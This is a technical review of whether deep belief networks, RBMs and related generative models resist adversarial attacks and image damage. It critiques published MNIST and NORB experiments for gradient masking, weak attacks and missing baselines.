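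| Network | On its own | Behind the autoencoder | With a smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| MLP, two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Softmax on 400 autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| CNN | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

Adding the autoencoder reduced the distortion needed to fool each network by 41% to 60%. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has more blind spots because its training doesn't use class labels. It learns to keep the average pixel error small, but a small pixel error in the wrong place can change the label. The first training stage of a DBN doesn't use class labels either. This similarity is strongest for detectors with frozen features, since fine-tuning adapts every layer to the labels.

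The first column also roughly replicates the earlier comparison. The network with autoencoder features again needed the most distortion, but only 13% to 17% more than the MLPs, and the CNN, trained with labels, nearly matched it. Gu and Rigazio print the distortion formula without the square root, so their figures are best compared only with one another. Still, the smaller gap suggests that much of the original one came from details of the networks and their training.

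Their own remedy was to encourage smoothness during labelled training by applying to every layer the derivative penalty that Rifai and colleagues had used for autoencoders. This raised the distortion needed for an attack by 8% to 27%, while clean error stayed the same or rose by up to half a percentage point. Adding random noise to every layer of the larger MLP during training did almost as well, raising the distortion to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. However, every penalised network still misclassified all the altered images.

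### Random binary units

The hidden units of an RBM are random, and a DBN can keep them random while it classifies. Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, tested networks with random hidden units, but trained them with labels and without RBMs. Each network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the stochastic versions averaged over 32 samples per layer.

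Their main proposal adds a penalty that discourages each layer from keeping information about the input that doesn't help to predict the label. They applied it either to all layers jointly or to one layer after another. They compared it with a network of ordinary sigmoid units and with a variational information bottleneck (VIB), which has a single random layer. They attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test digits with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change, by Euclidean length, that alters the decision.

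| Network | Clean error | Accuracy, targeted attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sigmoid units | 1.73% | 0% | 0% |
| VIB | 1.45% | 83.7% | 93.1% |
| Random binary units, no penalty | 1.44% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Random binary units, penalty layer by layer | 1.54% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Random binary units, joint penalty | 1.36% | 84.2% | 96.0% |

The penalty made little difference. Nearly all the apparent robustness came from the randomness. There are strong reasons to doubt the apparent implication that DBNs become more robust by sampling their hidden units.

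The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should succeed on every digit. An accuracy of 95.2% therefore means the search failed on most images, and is little evidence of how close the nearest adversarial examples were. The attack also minimizes the change, so its results lie just across the decision boundary, where a fresh random draw can easily restore the correct label. Nguyen and Choi don't explain how the attack computed gradients through the random units.

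The two accuracy columns show the same problem. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, so the untargeted attack should succeed at least as often. Yet it did worse on every stochastic network. In the targeted test, the network without a penalty misclassified about 17% of the altered images. An attacker who tried all nine wrong labels on each digit and kept the best result would reduce accuracy to about 83% or lower. The paper's own results therefore show that the 95.2% figure is too high.

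*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) later examined VIB with stronger tests and concluded that gradient masking is the main reason such models seem robust. One test used FGSM with ε = 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn every pixel the same grey. The classifier must then guess among ten digits, so its accuracy should not exceed about 10%. The VIB models stayed above 10%, which means their gradients often pointed in directions that did not help the attack. The study also ran PGD for 40 steps at ε = 0.2 with different numbers of restarts and again found signs of masking.

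These tests covered variational information bottleneck (VIB) models, not the fully binary networks. But binary units disturb gradients more than VIB's single random layer does, and averaging gradients over several runs has defeated another defence based on random units. No one has yet attacked the binary networks with averaged gradients, so their accuracy under attack remains unknown.

### A restricted Boltzmann machine as the classifier

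*Defence against adversarial attacks using classical and quantum-enhanced Boltzmann machines* comes closest to testing a DBN's building block. It used a single RBM with 40 hidden units, trained on MNIST images together with their labels. The RBM classified each image by picking the label with the lowest free energy. Its accuracy was 81.2% after FGSM, 83.2% after the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 83.4% after DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the image towards it. A CNN with standard defences scored lower against all three attacks.

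The paper gives no accuracy for the RBM on unaltered digits, so readers cannot tell how much damage the attacks did. The RBM had only 40 hidden units, while the purely generative RBM that Larochelle and Bengio trained had 6,000 and still misclassified 3.39% of digits. The small RBM's accuracy on unaltered digits may not have been far above 83%. If so, the attacks hardly affected it, which would explain why three very different attacks left it with almost the same accuracy.

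But attacks that use an RBM's own gradients should affect it. Neither DeepFool nor the Carlini–Wagner attack has a fixed limit on the size of a change, so both should fool the RBM on nearly every digit. The most likely explanation is that the altered digits came from attacks on another network, perhaps the CNN. The paper describes its attacks as white-box and says they are straightforward to apply to the ordinary RBM, but it doesn't say which network's gradients they used.

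Results for a second RBM in the same paper make this explanation more plausible. This RBM was trained using samples from a quantum annealer, a physical device, and white-box access to it would have been too expensive, according to the paper. Yet on digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels, it scored between 82.9% and 85.2% under the three attacks, close to the ordinary RBM's 84.5% to 87.2%. If the attacks had used the ordinary RBM's own gradients, it should have scored far lower than the annealer-trained RBM, which was not attacked that way.

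The paper also argues that RBMs should resist these attacks because they aren't trained with backpropagation. But the training method doesn't prevent a gradient attack, since the free energy is differentiable regardless of how the weights were found.

### The missing multi-step attack

Brief searches of arXiv and PubMed found no PGD or other strong multi-step attack on a standard DBN, though one may exist elsewhere. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *Is Spiking Secure?*, attacked a DBN whose units communicate by brief pulses, but they used a black-box search instead of gradients.

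Multi-step attacks on newer generative classifiers give some idea of how deep belief networks might fare. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) reports an experiment in which such an attack left a digit classifier with 83.8% accuracy at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 but only 8.9% at ε = 0.3. Testing only at a small budget would have made the classifier look fairly safe.

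Standard attack software would work on a fine-tuned DBN without changes. On small networks, researchers can also use formal verification to find adversarial examples and prove that no smaller change would work. With this method, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) showed that one form of adversarial training increased the necessary distortion by a factor of 4.2. Autoencoder features had an advantage of at most a factor of 1.5 in the experiments above, although the networks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

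A quicker calculation gives a guarantee of robustness without finding any adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a layer can stretch a change in its input by no more than the norm of its weight matrix, ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For a sigmoid layer, the limit is ‖W‖/4. The margin between two classes can fall no faster than the product of the limits of all the hidden layers and the length of u_y − u_k, the difference between the two classes' output weights. If this product is 8 and the margin is 4, no change with a Euclidean length below 0.5 can make the network score the rival class higher.

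Gradient masking can't distort this result, since the calculation uses only the weights and the margin. But the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. For AlexNet, a large CNN that classifies photographs, Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits for the eight layers that multiply to about 800,000. A large product doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, because there may be no real change that every layer stretches by its limit. Comparing the products for a DBN and an MLP of the same shape would still show whether pre-training had tightened or loosened the guarantee.

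## Side-by-side attacks on deep belief networks and other networks

Few researchers have tested a DBN and another kind of network against the same attack. Yang and Silver (2021), in *The Disadvantage of CNN versus DBN Image Classification Under Adversarial Conditions*, compared DBNs with CNNs and favoured the DBNs. Marchisio and colleagues attacked a DBN and an MLP with layers of the same size, and some of their results favoured the DBN while others favoured the MLP. Neither comparison shows whether generative pre-training makes a classifier harder to fool, because the networks also differed in other ways.

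### Deep belief networks against convolutional ones

Yang and Silver presented their paper at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2021. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's online schedule, *Program* (CAIAC, 2021), lists only the title and authors. Brief searches found one account of the result, in Shree, Mathew and Chowdhary's *A study on the deviations in performance of FNNs and CNNs* (2022), which reports that DBNs did better than CNNs on adversarial examples and that the CNNs suffered from a strong inductive bias. It doesn't mention the dataset, the networks, the attack or any accuracies, so the advantage could be large or very small.

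A CNN has two assumptions, or inductive biases, built into it before training: neighbouring pixels belong together, and a small pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. An ordinary DBN connects every pixel to every first-layer unit and has neither assumption built in. The second assumption could help an attacker, because a pattern that misleads a CNN's filter in one place will mislead it everywhere. But not every experiment shows this disadvantage. When Gu and Rigazio attacked undefended networks, the CNN needed slightly more distortion than the two MLPs.

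The meaning of "adversarial conditions" is also unclear here. The phrase could refer to a gradient attack, random noise, or covering parts of an image. *The Recognition of Partially Occluded Objects with Support Vector Machines* (Chu and Krzyżak, 2014) used covered images to compare networks including CNNs and DBNs. Shree and colleagues write of adversarial examples, but they also call their own FGSM images noisy, so their wording doesn't settle the question. If Yang and Silver used random changes, the result is little evidence of how a DBN would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst change. If they used gradients, the DBN's sigmoid units may have stalled the attack.

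Even a strong attack would leave the cause open. A DBN differs from a CNN in two respects, since it has generative pre-training and no convolution. Separating the two takes four networks:

| | Random initial weights | Generative pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MLP | DBN |
| Convolutional | CNN | CNN with pre-trained filters |

An MLP baseline separates the effect of pre-training (DBN versus MLP) from that of convolution (CNN versus MLP). Yang and Silver's title names only the DBN and the CNN, and the summary by Shree and colleagues mentions no MLP. If inductive bias explains the result, an MLP with random initial weights should do about as well as the DBN. The paper would then be evidence that convolution is a disadvantage under attack, but not evidence about generative training.

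The fourth network in the table is also practical. *Deep Adversarial Belief Networks* (2019) describes a CNN whose first-layer filters came from a convolutional DBN, and compares it with a CNN of the same structure trained directly on labels. With small training sets, the pre-trained CNN was more accurate and much more consistent from run to run. The word "adversarial" in the title refers to the training method, in which a second network learns to judge the DBN's output, and not to attacks on the DBN. The experiment involved no attacks, but the same pair of networks would suit a side-by-side attack.

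### A spiking deep belief network

Marchisio and colleagues compared a DBN with an MLP, but their DBN was a spiking network. Its units send each other brief, identical pulses instead of numbers, so a strong signal is a rapid series of pulses. A typical spiking unit keeps a running total of the pulses it receives. The total slowly decays, and the unit sends a pulse when it reaches a threshold. Engineers like such networks because a unit uses energy only when a pulse arrives.

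The images also have to be converted into spikes. Marchisio and colleagues scaled each MNIST pixel to a value between 0 and 0.2 and used the result as its probability of emitting a spike. White pixels therefore fire most often and black pixels never fire. Because the spikes are random, the same image produces a different pattern each time it is fed to the network.

The network qualifies as a DBN because its RBMs were first trained by persistent contrastive divergence, and training with labels followed. The RBMs used the Siegert function in place of the sigmoid. This function approximates how often a spiking unit fires for a given input, so the trained weights can be used in a network of spiking units. The DBN has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units and ten outputs, and it classified 96.2% of unaltered test digits correctly. The MLP has the same layers but was trained only by backpropagation,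 and it classified 97.13% correctly.

Before attacking the network, Marchisio and colleagues added random noise of magnitude δ to the test images, the training images or both. The table gives the spiking DBN's accuracy for some of their settings.

| δ | Test images, normal noise | Test images, uniform noise | Training images, normal noise | Training images, uniform noise | Both, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
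| 0.02 | 94.73% | 96.02% | 96.65% | 96.80% | 96.54% |
| 0.05 | 94.42% | 95.64% | 95.19% | 96.70% | 94.99% |
| 0.10 | 77.07% | 93.36% | 76.01% | 94.34% | 10.39% |
| 0.15 | 48.23% | 82.76% | 24.61% | 47.03% | 10.32% |
| 0.20 | 33.34% | 60.79% | 10.26% | 14.64% | 10.05% |
| 0.40 | 17.05% | 23.16% | 10.27% | 9.98% | 10.34% |

Normal noise seems far more harmful than uniform noise. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to its wider range of values, but much of the gap may reflect how they measured δ. If the uniform noise ran from 0 to δ, as it would with Matlab's standard function, its root-mean-square size was only 0.58δ. In that case, uniform noise with δ = 0.15 was about as large as normal noise with δ = 0.08. The accuracies at those two settings are almost identical, at 82.76% and 82.73%.

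At high levels, noise in the training images did more damage than noise in the test images. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for Deep Neural Networks and Spiking Neural Networks*, the master's thesis that contains the same experiment, Nanfa (2019) suggests that the network was learning the noise instead of useful information. This is a plausible weakness of generative pre-training, which trains a model to capture everything in its inputs. The gains at δ = 0.02 are about half a percentage point, and with one figure per setting, they could be ordinary variation between training runs.

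These results don't show which network is more vulnerable, because the MLP never received the noise. The scale of δ is also uncertain, since Marchisio and colleagues don't say whether they added the noise before or after shrinking the pixels to the range 0–0.2. If they added it after, δ = 0.15 would be three quarters of the full range.

They also added noise to just 20 pixels. The noise had almost no effect in a corner of the image but noticeably lowered accuracy near the centre, so they aimed their attack there.

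### The greedy attack

The attack is a black-box search that needs only the class probabilities. It tries to turn an image into a chosen target class while keeping the changes hard to see. It works inside a square window of N×N pixels and repeats these steps:

1. For each pixel, compute the standard deviation (SD) of the other pixels in the window around the window's average. People notice a change less where brightness already varies a lot.
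2. Compute the gap, which is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class.
3. Raise each pixel slightly, then lower it slightly, and record how the gap changes in each case.
4. Multiply each pixel's improvement by its SD, and pick the M pixels with the highest scores.
5. Change those pixels by a fixed amount in the better direction.
6. Add up every pixel's change divided by its SD. Stop when this total, the distance, passes a set limit.

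The attack is called greedy because each step makes the change that gives the best immediate improvement. With a 5×5 window, one step takes about 51 queries to the network, two for each pixel and one for the current image. A 7×7 window takes about 99. The distance isn't comparable with the budget ε because the same change adds more to the distance in an even area of the image than in a varied one.

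Marchisio and colleagues tried to make both networks misclassify one test digit, a "five", as a "three". Each step of the attack changed ten pixels by 10% of the intensity range, and the distance limit was 22. The table shows all the probabilities they tabulated.

| Network | Window | Step | Probability of "five" | Probability of "three" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | none | 0 | 98.79% | 0.89% | 0 |
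| MLP | 5×5 | 14 | 44.16% | 55.74% | 20.18 |
| MLP | 5×5 | 15 | 36.25% | 63.67% | 21.77 |
| MLP | 7×7 | 10 | 57.53% | 42.01% | 16.29 |
| MLP | 7×7 | 11 | 49.45% | 50.32% | 21.19 |
| Spiking DBN | none | 0 | 82.69% | 7.64% | 0 |
| Spiking DBN | 5×5 | 20 | 60.29% | 31.08% | 7.79 |
| Spiking DBN | 5×5 | 21 | 66.21% | 11.80% | 8.15 |
| Spiking DBN | 7×7 | 9 | 0% | 50.60% | 10.91 |
| Spiking DBN | 7×7 | 10 | 64.94% | 12.03% | 11.76 |

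With the small window, the MLP's classification changed but the spiking DBN's did not. With the large window, both changed, and the spiking DBN's changed at about half the MLP's distance. One step later, the spiking DBN again classified the digit as a "five".

### Why the result cannot support "more robust"

The small-window result is weak evidence that the spiking DBN is more robust than the MLP, because the two networks faced changes of very different size. The MLP changed its decision only at a distance of 20.18, while the figures for the spiking DBN end at 8.15, a distance at which the MLP also still classified the image as a "five". Marchisio and colleagues say that "five" remained the top prediction at the other steps, but they give no distance beyond 8.15, so readers can't tell whether the attack on the spiking DBN ever used the rest of the distance it was allowed.

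The large-window result makes the MLP look more robust than it is, because an attacker can stop at the first altered image that the network misclassifies, which here is the one from step 9. The network's later return to the correct label helps the defender only if the network would also classify the step 9 image correctly on another try.

The choice of target also matters. At step 9, the spiking DBN assigned a probability of 49.40% to "eight" and 0% to "five". An untargeted attack, in which any wrong class counts as success, might have succeeded earlier.

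Testing one digit can't show how often an attack works. If an attack fails on the only image tested, an exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. For both networks, many other digits may be easier or harder to attack than this "five".

Even with thousands of digits, this design couldn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the DBN is both pre-trained and spiking. Adding an ordinary DBN with the same layers would separate the two effects. Nanfa concedes that the experiment leaves its main question unanswered. Yet both the thesis and the paper end with the question of what makes spiking networks more robust to targeted attacks, which assumes a difference that hasn't been shown.

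### How random spikes can reverse a decision

Between steps 9 and 10, the probability of "five" jumped from 0% to 64.94%, although the attack changed only ten pixels by a tenth of the range. A smooth network's output would rarely change so much after such a small change to the input, so random spikes are a simpler explanation.

Suppose the network sees each image for 100 time steps. A white pixel that fires with probability 0.2 at each step sends 20 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the attack lowers the pixel by a tenth of the range, the average falls to 18, a change of half a standard deviation. Much of the random variation averages out over hundreds of pixels, but an image near the decision boundary can still fall on either side. The change from "three" at step 9 to "five" at step 10 could come partly from the difference between two random draws.

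Nanfa's thesis supports this explanation with a different spiking network, a liquid state machine, which has fixed internal connections and a trained output layer. This network also turns MNIST pixels into random spikes. In 16 tests on the same unaltered digits, its accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 73.04%, and Nanfa attributes the variation to the spikes. The predicted class probably changed for more digits than this range suggests, because new errors can be offset by new correct predictions. Nanfa notes that under the greedy attack, a digit could be misclassified at one step and classified correctly again at the next. The attack succeeded on one of three digits.

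The same randomness can also lead the attack to choose the wrong pixels. The attack chooses a pixel by comparing the gap before and after a small change to it, but each measurement uses new spikes. In the example above, the difference between two spike counts for a single pixel has a standard deviation of 5.7, while the real change is 2. Presenting each version 32 times and averaging would reduce the standard deviation to 1, but variation in the other pixels would require even more repeats. Marchisio and colleagues don't describe any averaging, so the attack may often have picked pixels almost at random.

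The recorded distances fit this. With the small window, each step added an average of 1.44 to the distance against the MLP but only 0.39 against the spiking DBN, even though the steps changed the same number of pixels by the same amount in the same part of the same image. The attack on the spiking DBN may have kept undoing its own earlier changes, as a search that follows noise would, but the published figures can't confirm this. Better choices of pixels in even areas can't explain the difference, because they would raise the distance.

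One could easily check this by showing the network the original "five" and the images from steps 9 and 10 a hundred times each, and counting how often it classifies each as a "three".

### An attack that fails can look like robustness

Besides summarising Yang and Silver, Shree and colleagues ran their own comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks, without pre-training. They trained three MLPs and four CNNs on MNIST, all with rectified linear units, which pass positive sums on unchanged and output 0 otherwise. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0.1 to 16. The table shows five of the seven.

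| ε | MLP, 32 units | MLP, 256 units | MLP, 256 and 32 units | CNN, 3 convolutions | CNN, 8 convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | not reported | 96.20% | 97.70% | 99.47% | 99.45% |
| 0.1 | 39.11% | 88.69% | 94.02% | 94.50% | 96.47% |
| 0.3 | 25.21% | 87.03% | 87.66% | 37.50% | 79.11% |
| 0.5 | 23.44% | 88.97% | 91.35% | 14.50% | 65.15% |
| 1 | 18.80% | 88.61% | 89.47% | 16.39% | 40.38% |
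| 16 | 21.23% | 86.20% | 91.74% | 19.17% | 16.73% |

In *An Experimental Study on the Deviations in Performance of FNNS and CNNS*, Mathew, Shree and Chowdhary (2023) conclude that fully connected networks are much more robust than CNNs. They repeat the claim that fully connected networks stay above 85% at any noise level.

The two larger MLPs' accuracy of about 90% at ε = 0.5 can't be real robustness, because an attacker with that budget can turn every digit the same grey and reduce any classifier to guessing. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a many-step attack at ε = 0.5 reduced even an adversarially trained CNN to 0% accuracy on MNIST.

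The example images that Shree and colleagues print for ε = 1 are pure noise, with no visible digit. They leave explaining how an MLP can still classify such images to future work. The most likely explanation is that the attack did not change most of the digits.

Accuracy in the table is nearly the same at every ε. One cause could be the rounding problem that Mahmood and colleagues found in very confident networks, which makes the loss gradient exactly zero, so FGSM changes nothing however large ε is. This would explain the pattern if it happened for almost nine digits in ten. An error in the code or a test on the wrong images could also produce it. Shree and colleagues don't report how many images FGSM altered, and they tried no other attack.

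The small MLP's result adds to the doubt. This network has the same design as the 256-unit MLP and, according to Shree and colleagues, similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but its accuracy fell to 39.11% at the smallest budget. They attribute the gap between the two MLPs to the larger layer's better features, but a difference in how often the gradient vanished would explain it just as well.

The ranking of the networks may therefore depend on where FGSM worked, and a DBN could appear more robust than a CNN for the same reason. The results also show why such a comparison should include an MLP. Someone who tested only a DBN and a CNN and found a similar gap might attribute it to generative pre-training, even though the gap here appears without pre-training.

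### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of pre-training needs to compare a DBN with an otherwise identical MLP that starts from random weights and is equally accurate on unaltered inputs. It also needs several kinds of strong attack, many images and several training runs.

"Identical" means the same layers, the same type of unit and the same labelled training, so if one network uses spiking units, the other should too. Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026) used this kind of matched design for a different question. They replaced only the final classifier in three standard CNNs with one based on fuzzy rules, then attacked both versions of each CNN on four image datasets with PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. The effect of the replacement depended on the CNN. The effect of pre-training may also depend on the network, especially since pre-training improves accuracy in networks with large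 layers and reduces it in those with small ones. Experiments should therefore compare a DBN and an MLP at several sizes.

Networks should be compared at the same clean accuracy, because one that starts with lower accuracy can end with lower accuracy under attack without being easier to fool. Suppose an attack cuts a DBN from 96% to 72% and an MLP from 98% to 73.5%. The MLP is more accurate under attack, but both networks have kept 75% of their original accuracy. One can stop training when the two reach the same clean accuracy, or attack only the digits that both classify correctly. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes rescaling the accuracies so that both networks start level, then comparing the areas under their curves of accuracy against ε. It also warns that a more accurate model is not always more robust.

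A comparison should test each network with PGD, using that network's own gradients and several restarts, and with a black-box attack in case those gradients are unreliable. It should also test each network on the examples made against the other, but these transferred examples can't replace a direct attack. The many-step attack that reduced the CNN's accuracy to 0% left a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, at 78% on the same altered digits. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* therefore includes a separate attack designed for nearest neighbours.

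The evaluation in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) is a good example to follow. It combines attacks that use gradients, class probabilities, final labels and transferred examples, under several distance measures, and adds an attack designed for the structure of the defended model. Using several distance measures matters because, as the paper points out, a defence can resist small changes to every pixel and still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

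Designing the attack for the model is especially important if a DBN uses its generative side. The thesis *Top-down processing of noisy and adversarial stimuli in deep generative models* passes altered images up and down through an energy-based network to clean them before classification. It reports very encouraging results for MNIST, with a reservation for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. An attack on such a system has to include the passes up and down, just as the attack that defeated Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder covered both the autoencoder and the classifier behind it.

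With 1,000 test digits, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Testing both networks on the same digits allows a more sensitive comparison. If the attack fools only the MLP on 60 digits and only the DBN on 40, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time.

A comparison should train each type of network several times, because testing on more images doesn't correct for an unusual training run. If accuracy under attack varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points, a three-point difference between one DBN and one MLP could easily be due to chance. Training ten of each reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.2 points to 1.3. A network with random units or spikes can also classify the same image differently each time, so the comparison should test every altered image repeatedly and report the share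 of wrong answers for each.

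## Random noise and covered image parts

Researchers began testing DBNs on damaged images before anyone had described adversarial examples for deep networks. These tests change pixels chosen at random, without a search for the most harmful change. They are still useful because they cover standard DBNs, and one compares the same network with and without a generative model in use during classification.

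### A white border around the digit

In *Deep networks for robust visual recognition*, Tang and Eliasmith (2010) trained a DBN on MNIST using the method of Hinton and colleagues, then fine-tuned it with labels for 30 passes. They altered the test images in three ways: adding a white border that did not touch the digit, adding a rectangular block of random size and position, and turning randomly chosen pixels white. The table gives the error rates of this network and the variants described below.

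| Network | Undamaged | White border | Covering block | Random white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DBN | 1.03% | 66.14% | 33.78% | 79.83% |
| DBN with local first layer | 1.19% | 2.46% | 21.84% | 65.50% |
| The same DBN with refilling | 1.24% | 1.29% | 19.09% | 3.83% |
| Standard DBN, trained on damaged digits too | 1.68% | 1.95% | 8.72% | 8.01% |
| DBN with local first layer, trained on damaged digits too | 1.61% | 1.77% | 8.39% | 6.64% |

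The standard DBN misclassified two thirds of the digits with a border, although every stroke was still visible. With random white pixels, its error rate was only slightly below the 90% expected from random guessing.

Tang and Eliasmith attribute the errors to the first layer. Each of its units connects to all 784 pixels, and the weights far from the unit's main area are small but not zero. The outermost ring of the image alone has 108 pixels, so a white border gives each unit many small inputs that were absent in training. This weakness was predicted earlier for pixels that are black in every training image, and generative pre-training did not remove it. An MLP might do just as badly, but the experiment did not include one.

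### Local connections in the first layer

The first remedy gives each first-layer unit a randomly placed patch of 7×7 pixels and no connections outside it. Contrastive divergence stays the same except for a mask M_ij, which is 1 if pixel i lies in the patch of unit j and 0 otherwise:

ΔW_ij = η(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon) M_ij.

With 500 units, the first layer shrinks from 392,000 weights to 24,500. The higher layers remain fully connected.

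The restriction makes the RBM a somewhat worse model of digits. After training with 25 steps of contrastive divergence, the restricted RBM gave test digits an average log-probability of −94.6 nats, compared with −86.3 for a fully connected RBM trained with up to 25 steps. Yet the error on digits with a border fell from 66.14% to 2.46%, so a better model of the inputs does not by itself make a more robust classifier.

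Local connections confine the effect of damage in one part of an image to the units connected to that part, so they help much less when the damage is spread across the whole image. If a tenth of all pixels turn white at random, only about 0.6% of 7×7 patches (0.9⁴⁹) remain unchanged, which fits the small improvement on random white pixels, where the error rate fell from 79.83% to 65.50%. An attack such as FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so it would affect every patch.

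### Freeing and refilling hidden units

The second remedy uses a generative model during classification. Tang and Eliasmith train an extra RBM with 1,000 hidden units on the first-layer activities that undamaged digits produce. They prefer this to the DBN's own upper layers because an RBM's free energy is easy to compute exactly. The network then classifies a damaged image v as follows:

1. Compute the first-layer activities h¹ from the image.
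2. For each first-layer unit, let the extra RBM predict its value from all the other units, and calculate how far the free energy would fall if the unit took that value. Free the units for which the fall exceeds a threshold, and hold the others fixed.
3. Run 50 rounds of Gibbs sampling in the extra RBM, updating only the free units. Call the refilled activities g.
4. Reconstruct the image from g as v̂, and give each pixel a reliability u_i = 1 − |v_i − v̂_i|.
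5. Multiply each pixel by its reliability and compute the first-layer activities again. Average them with g, giving the image more influence on units whose patches contain reliable pixels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0.2, then pass the result up through the remaining layers.

Refilling cut the error on random white pixels from 65.50% to 3.83%. The network was trained without such noise, yet it made fewer errors than the two networks trained with it. On digits partly covered by a block, refilling cut the error only from 21.84% to 19.09%. When Tang and Eliasmith gave the algorithm the block's location, the error dropped to 10%. So the extra RBM can replace missing features fairly well, but the algorithm often fails to identify which ones are missing. Training on damaged digits worked better against blocks than either version of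 refilling, with error rates below 9%.

Tang and Eliasmith point out that the same procedure works with any feed-forward classifier whose first layer has local connections, so it does not require a DBN. The 3.83% result therefore comes from the extra RBM rather than the classifier's pre-training.

*Robust Visual Recognition Using Multilayer Generative Neural Networks* (Tang, 2010) applied the method to digits on noisy backgrounds. On random noise, the error rate was 4.48%, compared with 6.73% for DBNs used as ordinary classifiers. On backgrounds cut from photographs, the rates were 14.03% and 14.34%, a difference that could be due to chance even with 50,000 test digits. In both cases, Tang had first adjusted the first-layer weights so that a digit on a noisy background produced nearly the same activities as its clean copy. The gain on random noise may come from this adjustment as much as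 from refilling. Classification took about one second per image. Tang writes that CNNs handle noise and covering about as well as the local DBN without refilling, but his table of error rates includes no CNN.

In *Deep Belief Networks for Image Denoising*, Keyvanrad (2014) switches off the top-layer DBN units that respond to noise and reconstructs the digit from the remaining units. This cut the mean squared pixel error by 65.9%, but lower pixel error alone doesn't prove that classification improves.

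### Objects with one half blacked out

If a DBN can reconstruct images, it might recognise partly covered objects better than a purely discriminative classifier. Chu and Krzyżak tested this on small NORB, a set of photographs of objects in five categories, with 24,300 images for training and as many for testing. They blacked out a random half of each image. Their DBNs had two layers of 2,000 or 4,000 hidden units and were trained with 200 passes of pre-training and 50 of fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a CNN and a support vector machine (SVM) that worked directly on the pixels.

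Each classifier was trained on whole images, half-covered images, or a mixture of the two. The table shows average accuracies over three runs. Its column headings list the training images before the arrow and the test images after it.

| Classifier | Whole → whole | Whole → covered | Covered → whole | Covered → covered | Mixed → whole | Mixed → covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 82.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 69.2% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
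| CNN | 83.1% | 19.9% | 30.4% | 58.5% | 76.9% | 66.5% |
| DBN, binary inputs, 2,000 units | 87.3% | 21.4% | 19.3% | 70.8% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| DBN, binary inputs, 4,000 units | 84.1% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
| DBN, Gaussian inputs, 4,000 units | 83.2% | 25.8% | 69.3% | 65.2% | 71.4% | 67.9% |

Guessing among five categories gives 20% accuracy. After training on whole images, every classifier scored at or near that level on covered ones, and the best DBN reached only 25.8%. Chu and Krzyżak conclude that the data do not support their hypothesis when a DBN runs discriminatively, as a fine-tuned DBN does. However, the images were so badly damaged that this test could hardly have shown a difference between the classifiers. A smaller black area might have revealed one.

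The columns for training on covered images are more informative because accuracy there is well above chance. The binary DBNs were 1.6 points more accurate than the SVM when all training images were half-covered, and slightly less accurate after mixed training. The CNN did worst in both cases, but it may have been a weak CNN. It reached 83.1% on whole images, while a published CNN had reached 93.8%, though that one used both pictures of each stereo pair and Chu and Krzyżak used only one.

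In an exception to the general pattern, the DBN with Gaussian inputs recognised 69.3% of whole objects after training only on half-covered ones. Chu and Krzyżak suggest that its generative model learned features of the parts that also apply to the whole. But the binary DBNs also had generative pre-training and stayed at chance, so the type of input unit, or the much lower learning rates used with it, must have played a part.

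Chu and Krzyżak note that fine-tuning could also have erased an advantage that pre-training had created. They propose testing the DBN before backpropagation, or using a deep Boltzmann machine.

### Filling in the missing parts of faces

In *On Deep Generative Models with Applications to Recognition*, Ranzato, Susskind and colleagues kept the generative model intact and used it to repair images before classifying them. They trained a DBN on about 100,000 unlabelled 48×48-pixel images of faces. They then trained a linear classifier on top to recognise seven facial expressions, using about 4,000 labelled faces and without fine-tuning the layers below.

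Their first layer is not an ordinary RBM but a gated model with two kinds of hidden unit. Units of one kind, h^m, influence how bright each pixel should be. Those of the other kind, h^c, control which pixels should vary together. Given both, the pixels x follow a Gaussian distribution:

p(x | h^m, h^c) = N(ΣMh^m, Σ), with Σ = (C diag(h^c) Cᵀ + I)^(−1).

M and C contain the learned filters for the two kinds of unit. Suppose a filter in C measures the difference between two neighbouring pixels. While its unit has a high value, the model gives higher probability to similar values for the two pixels. An edge between them produces a strong filter response, which lowers the unit's value and lets the pixels differ. An ordinary Gaussian RBM can't do this, because it treats the pixels as independent once the hidden units are known.

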